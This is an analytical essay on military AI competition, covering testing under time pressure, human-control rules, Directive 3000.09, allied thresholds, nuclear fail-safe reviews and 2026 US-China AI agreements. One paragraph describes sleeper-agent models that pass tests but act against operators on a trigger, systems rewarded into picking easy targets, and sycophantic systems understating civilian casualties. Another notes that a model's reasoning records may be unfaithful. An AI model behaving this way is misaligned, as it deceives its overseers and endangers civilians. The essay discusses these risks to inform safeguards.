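Paul Scharre argued in the *Texas National Security Review* in 2021 that military AI is not an arms race. In an arms race, rivals usually build up weapons or military spending unusually fast in response to each other. Scharre argued that military AI was too small a part of defence budgets to fit this description, and that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like the computer than the missile. A military can buy such technology for routine work, such as payroll, without competing with a rival.

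Hegseth's strategy partly supports this objection. Two of its seven projects mainly concern office work and chatbot access for the department's staff. He attributed the pace of the race to commercial innovation in the United States, and the unclassified text does not name China. The 30-day rule also ties the military's timetable to the release schedules of American AI companies, so it would require the same updates even if China stopped developing military AI. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, describe a Pentagon official's case for using AI across the whole workforce, for efficiency as well as fighting.

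In *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, Singh objects that Hegseth treats the race as a fact without arguing for it. Outsiders can't measure who is ahead, she writes, so they depend on figures from companies that profit from the contest. Even so, officials on both sides could skip checks because they believe they are behind, whether or not they are.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than "arms race" usually suggests. Hegseth cites competition with adversaries as a reason to hurry, and Chinese leaders want intelligent combat capabilities sooner. It is unclear how much this competition speeds up either country, because both would adopt a good deal of AI anyway. Scharre himself accepted that a security dilemma could push states to skimp on testing, even without an arms race.

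### How a race could make mistakes more likely

The most direct danger is shorter testing. If a model makes serious mistakes at a rate *e*, the chance that it completes *n* independent trials without one is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when *n* is about 3/*e*. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, testers therefore need about 3,000 trials without a serious mistake.

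A team that could run and grade 100 realistic trials a day would need all 30 days of Hegseth's window. If it had only ten days, trials with no serious mistakes would rule out only serious-mistake rates above about three in 1,000. On a day with 1,000 targets, the force could then expect as many as three serious mistakes without knowing it. If a new model arrived every month, the team would also have to start its trials again each time.

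Testers can save time by automating many trials and, if companies allow it, by starting work on a model before its public release. Waiting also does harm if the new model makes half as many mistakes as the old one, because a month of extra testing prolongs the avoidable errors. The danger comes from adopting a model because it is new, before anyone knows whether it is better at the military task.

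More trials would not catch every fault. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn of "sleeper agents", models tampered with so that they behave normally in tests but act against their operators when a particular trigger appears. They also describe subtler failures. Developers who reward a system for confirmed targets may train it to select easy, unimportant ones. A system that gives users the answers they want may underestimate civilian casualties when an accurate figure would get in the way of the mission. Finding such faults is slow because testers have to examine how a model was trained and try to provoke the behaviour.

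Another risk of earlier fielding is that staff may start to depend on a system before anyone finds its problems. Suppose a headquarters introduces a planning tool in March, reassigns half its planners in April and discovers a serious flaw in June. If it switches the tool off, it will have half as many planners as before. The commander may keep using the tool and hope that people catch the errors, especially if a rival is mobilising.

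Allies also face pressure to keep up with the fastest member. Suppose the United States installs a new model every month, while another ally spends six months checking each one, about as long as NATO Maven took to get its initial accreditation. The ally would always be about six versions behind. It could accept the American tests, use an older model that may produce different recommendations, or stay out of operations that depend on the new one. A small country with few specialists would probably accept the American tests, so a US decision to shorten those tests would affect its soldiers too.

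Hegseth also wants the department's AI contracts to allow "any lawful use", without further limits from the supplier. European governments can write stricter contracts for their own systems, but in a joint headquarters their officers may receive recommendations from a system whose contract terms those governments would not have accepted.

### Requiring a human decision

The most common proposal is that a person must decide on every use of force. This would prevent automated systems from fighting each other before anybody can intervene. How much it slows a response depends on the task. If a person needs two minutes to decide, a ten-minute strike sequence takes 12 minutes, or 20 percent longer. A missile defence that reacts in ten seconds would take 130 seconds, 13 times as long, and the missile might already have landed. Most versions therefore need an exception for defences against incoming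 missiles.

The rule alone changes little for decision support systems, because a person already approves each strike. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the software has shaped the decision before that person sees it, for example by choosing which three options to show. A government could follow the rule in every case while its officers approve recommendations they have no time to check.

A headquarters could test whether officers catch errors before approving targets by secretly adding known errors to training exercises. If officers reject eight of ten bad targets at a normal pace but only three at the pace of a major campaign, the commander knows that the headquarters needs more people or fewer targets. The test would take some training time but would not slow an actual operation.

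### The gap in Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing of the weapons it covers. Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but the directive does not ban them.

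Suppose a drone identifies a truck as a missile launcher and attacks it without further orders. Unless an exception applies, the directive requires senior approval before the military can use such a drone. Suppose instead that decision support software makes the same identification, puts the truck at the top of a list and sends its coordinates to a rocket crew after an officer clicks "approve". The directive's rules on autonomy do not cover this software, although a mistaken identification would kill the same people in both cases.

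Rosen and Anderson-Samways want to extend the directive. For each engagement, the military would have to name one accountable person in the chain of command. Operators would carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle. The system would keep logs and a readable record of its reasoning, and lawyers would review the software as a "means or method of warfare". These rules address hasty checking and the difficulty of working out afterwards who approved what.

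Repeated reviews would take the most time. If each target goes through four stages, with a ten-minute review at each, 1,000 targets need 40,000 minutes, or about 667 hours of work. Twenty reviewers would need more than 33 hours. To finish within a 12-hour shift, the headquarters would need 56 reviewers. The military could provide them, since Maven is supposed to save far more staff than that, but they would offset part of the saving.

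A readable record may also mislead investigators, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation that had little to do with how it reached its answer. Rosen and Anderson-Samways therefore propose purchasing standards that require faithful reasoning records and disclosure of any limits on interpreting the system, though nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a record is faithful.

A directive is also politically weak because it is department policy, which the defence secretary can change, and Hegseth's new board may waive requirements that are not in statute. Rules that Congress passed would last longer. Congress has already provided for a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more money for testing before that framework is ready.

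### Thresholds that each ally declares

Allies could tell one another in peacetime what evidence and approval their forces need before acting on an AI recommendation. For example, Germany might require two independent sensors and a colonel's approval for a strike on a launcher, while another ally might require only one sensor and a major's approval. The commander could then assign aircraft accordingly, instead of discovering the difference when a target is about to move.

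Agreeing on thresholds in advance would usually save time in a crisis, but allies would have to negotiate them and keep them up to date. If each of 32 allies had to reconfirm its threshold after every monthly software update, NATO would need 384 confirmations a year. NATO could reduce that number by requiring a new confirmation only when tests show that an update changes how the system identifies targets.

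Publishing the thresholds would reassure a rival that allied forces will not fire on a single doubtful reading, but it would also show the rival how much it can do before they react. Sharing them only within the alliance would avoid some of that risk but would not reassure the rival. The alliance could compromise by publishing the general rule, such as "no strike on another state's territory on the basis of one source", and keeping the numbers secret.

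A declaration also doesn't make a strict ally faster, because its forces may still have to call the capital.

### Fail-safe reviews of nuclear systems

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent check of whether a country's nuclear weapons and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for new reviews that take AI into account in every nuclear-armed country. It argues that keeping a person in charge of the launch decision is not enough, because AI is entering the work that informs that decision, including intelligence analysis, warning, targeting and cyber operations. Reviewers used to assume that systems would behave largely as designed and that engineers could test them adequately, but those assumptions may no longer hold.

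Reviewers would look for hidden dependencies between warnings. Suppose a president receives one attack warning from a satellite command and another from an intelligence agency. In the first-strike model, one warning puts the estimated chance of attack at 16 percent, and two independent warnings raise it to 78 percent. If both organisations used the same AI model on the same data, the second warning adds no information and the estimate should stay at 16 percent. A side that strikes at 40 percent would then start a war because it counted one warning twice. Reviewers could find this dependency in peacetime by tracing each warning back to its source.

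The review itself would not delay a decision in a crisis, but its recommendations might, for instance by requiring a second source that uses different software. The findings of a year-long review could soon be out of date if the models change every month, unless the government also promises not to update certain nuclear systems between reviews. Governments would also keep most of the findings secret, so a rival would have to trust that the problems had been fixed.

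The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) proposes that the nuclear powers formally commit, ideally in a binding agreement, to keeping effective human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. They would also discuss automated "firebreaks" that stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation, and would move away from plans for prompt nuclear retaliation.

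A firebreak would work well against known dangers, such as a strike order for a site on a protected list. It would be much less effective against inadvertent escalation, because programmers cannot block actions that cross an opponent's red line if they do not know the red line exists. Giving up prompt retaliation would give leaders more time than any of the other measures, but it would be riskiest for countries whose weapons might not survive a first strike, so they have the strongest reason to refuse.

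### Published principles of use

Governments have found it easiest to agree on general principles. The United States launched a political declaration on responsible military AI in 2023, and more than 50 countries had endorsed it by late 2024, though China and Russia had not. NATO has its own principles of responsible use.

Principles like these barely reduce speed, partly because they require little. A requirement that a system be "reliable" does not specify an error rate, and nobody outside a country's armed forces can check it. The principles are also easy to revise. The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020, and in January Hegseth ordered officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his strategy. He rejected "utopian idealism" under the heading of "responsible AI".

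In the stag hunt, even a vague promise might help a little by raising trust. A more specific one would help more, because a government that broke it would be more likely to be embarrassed. For example, a state could publish the number of people who must approve a strike on a nuclear-armed country and invite foreign officers to watch an exercise that follows this procedure. It might still use a different procedure in a war, but it would have to train its staff in both, and somebody might leak the secret one.

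### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have discussed military AI before. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, but the delegations were mismatched, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing included political and foreign policy officials. When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima that November, both supported "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to a White House statement quoted in Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*. This parallel political statement lacked the force of a treaty and covered only nuclear weapons.

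The talks under President Trump began differently, through finance and trade officials, who do not normally write the rules for air strikes. *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, would lead them. China's commerce ministry later said that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

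During Xi's visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). The two governments then published similar accounts of their agreements. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a China-US AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. The White House text, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes, has the same two items but uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and sets the next exchange "by" November.

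Neither of these passages mentions weapons or human control. In a separate item, Xinhua reports that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. The memorandum was still a plan in September, but it could matter more for unintended escalation than the AI dialogue.

Bessent said the channel would let each government quickly warn the other of a serious incident with one of its own models. But by mid-November, officials had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

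Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that under their agreement people should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes". He added that the technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later in the interview, he described the agreement differently, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The quotations are from AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report.

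These versions would have very different effects. If a person must take part in "any" military decision that involves AI, the rule could cover every target. If it applies only to launching a major operation, one general could approve a campaign of 1,000 strikes and leave the remaining decisions to software. The US campaign against Iran would have easily satisfied the narrower version, because people ordered it and approved its targets.

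In China's published account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account mentions neither military decisions nor an agreement about them. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that on the day of the meeting, Trump rejected global regulation of AI.

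Bessent described the agreement in a television interview. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how it would work. Neither Bessent's remarks nor Xinhua's account defines a "major" action, specifies what the human has to do, or includes any check on compliance. In 2024, by contrast, the White House announced the understanding on nuclear weapons in a written statement.

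If the troops had already boarded the Chinese ship when American officers discovered the chatbot's mistake, Washington would have wanted to tell Beijing within minutes that the operation was an error. It might have used the September channel, but it is unclear from the public descriptions whether a false intelligence report like this one counts as an AI incident, or whether the officials at the other end could reach the Chinese navy. A more precise arrangement would have to settle both questions.
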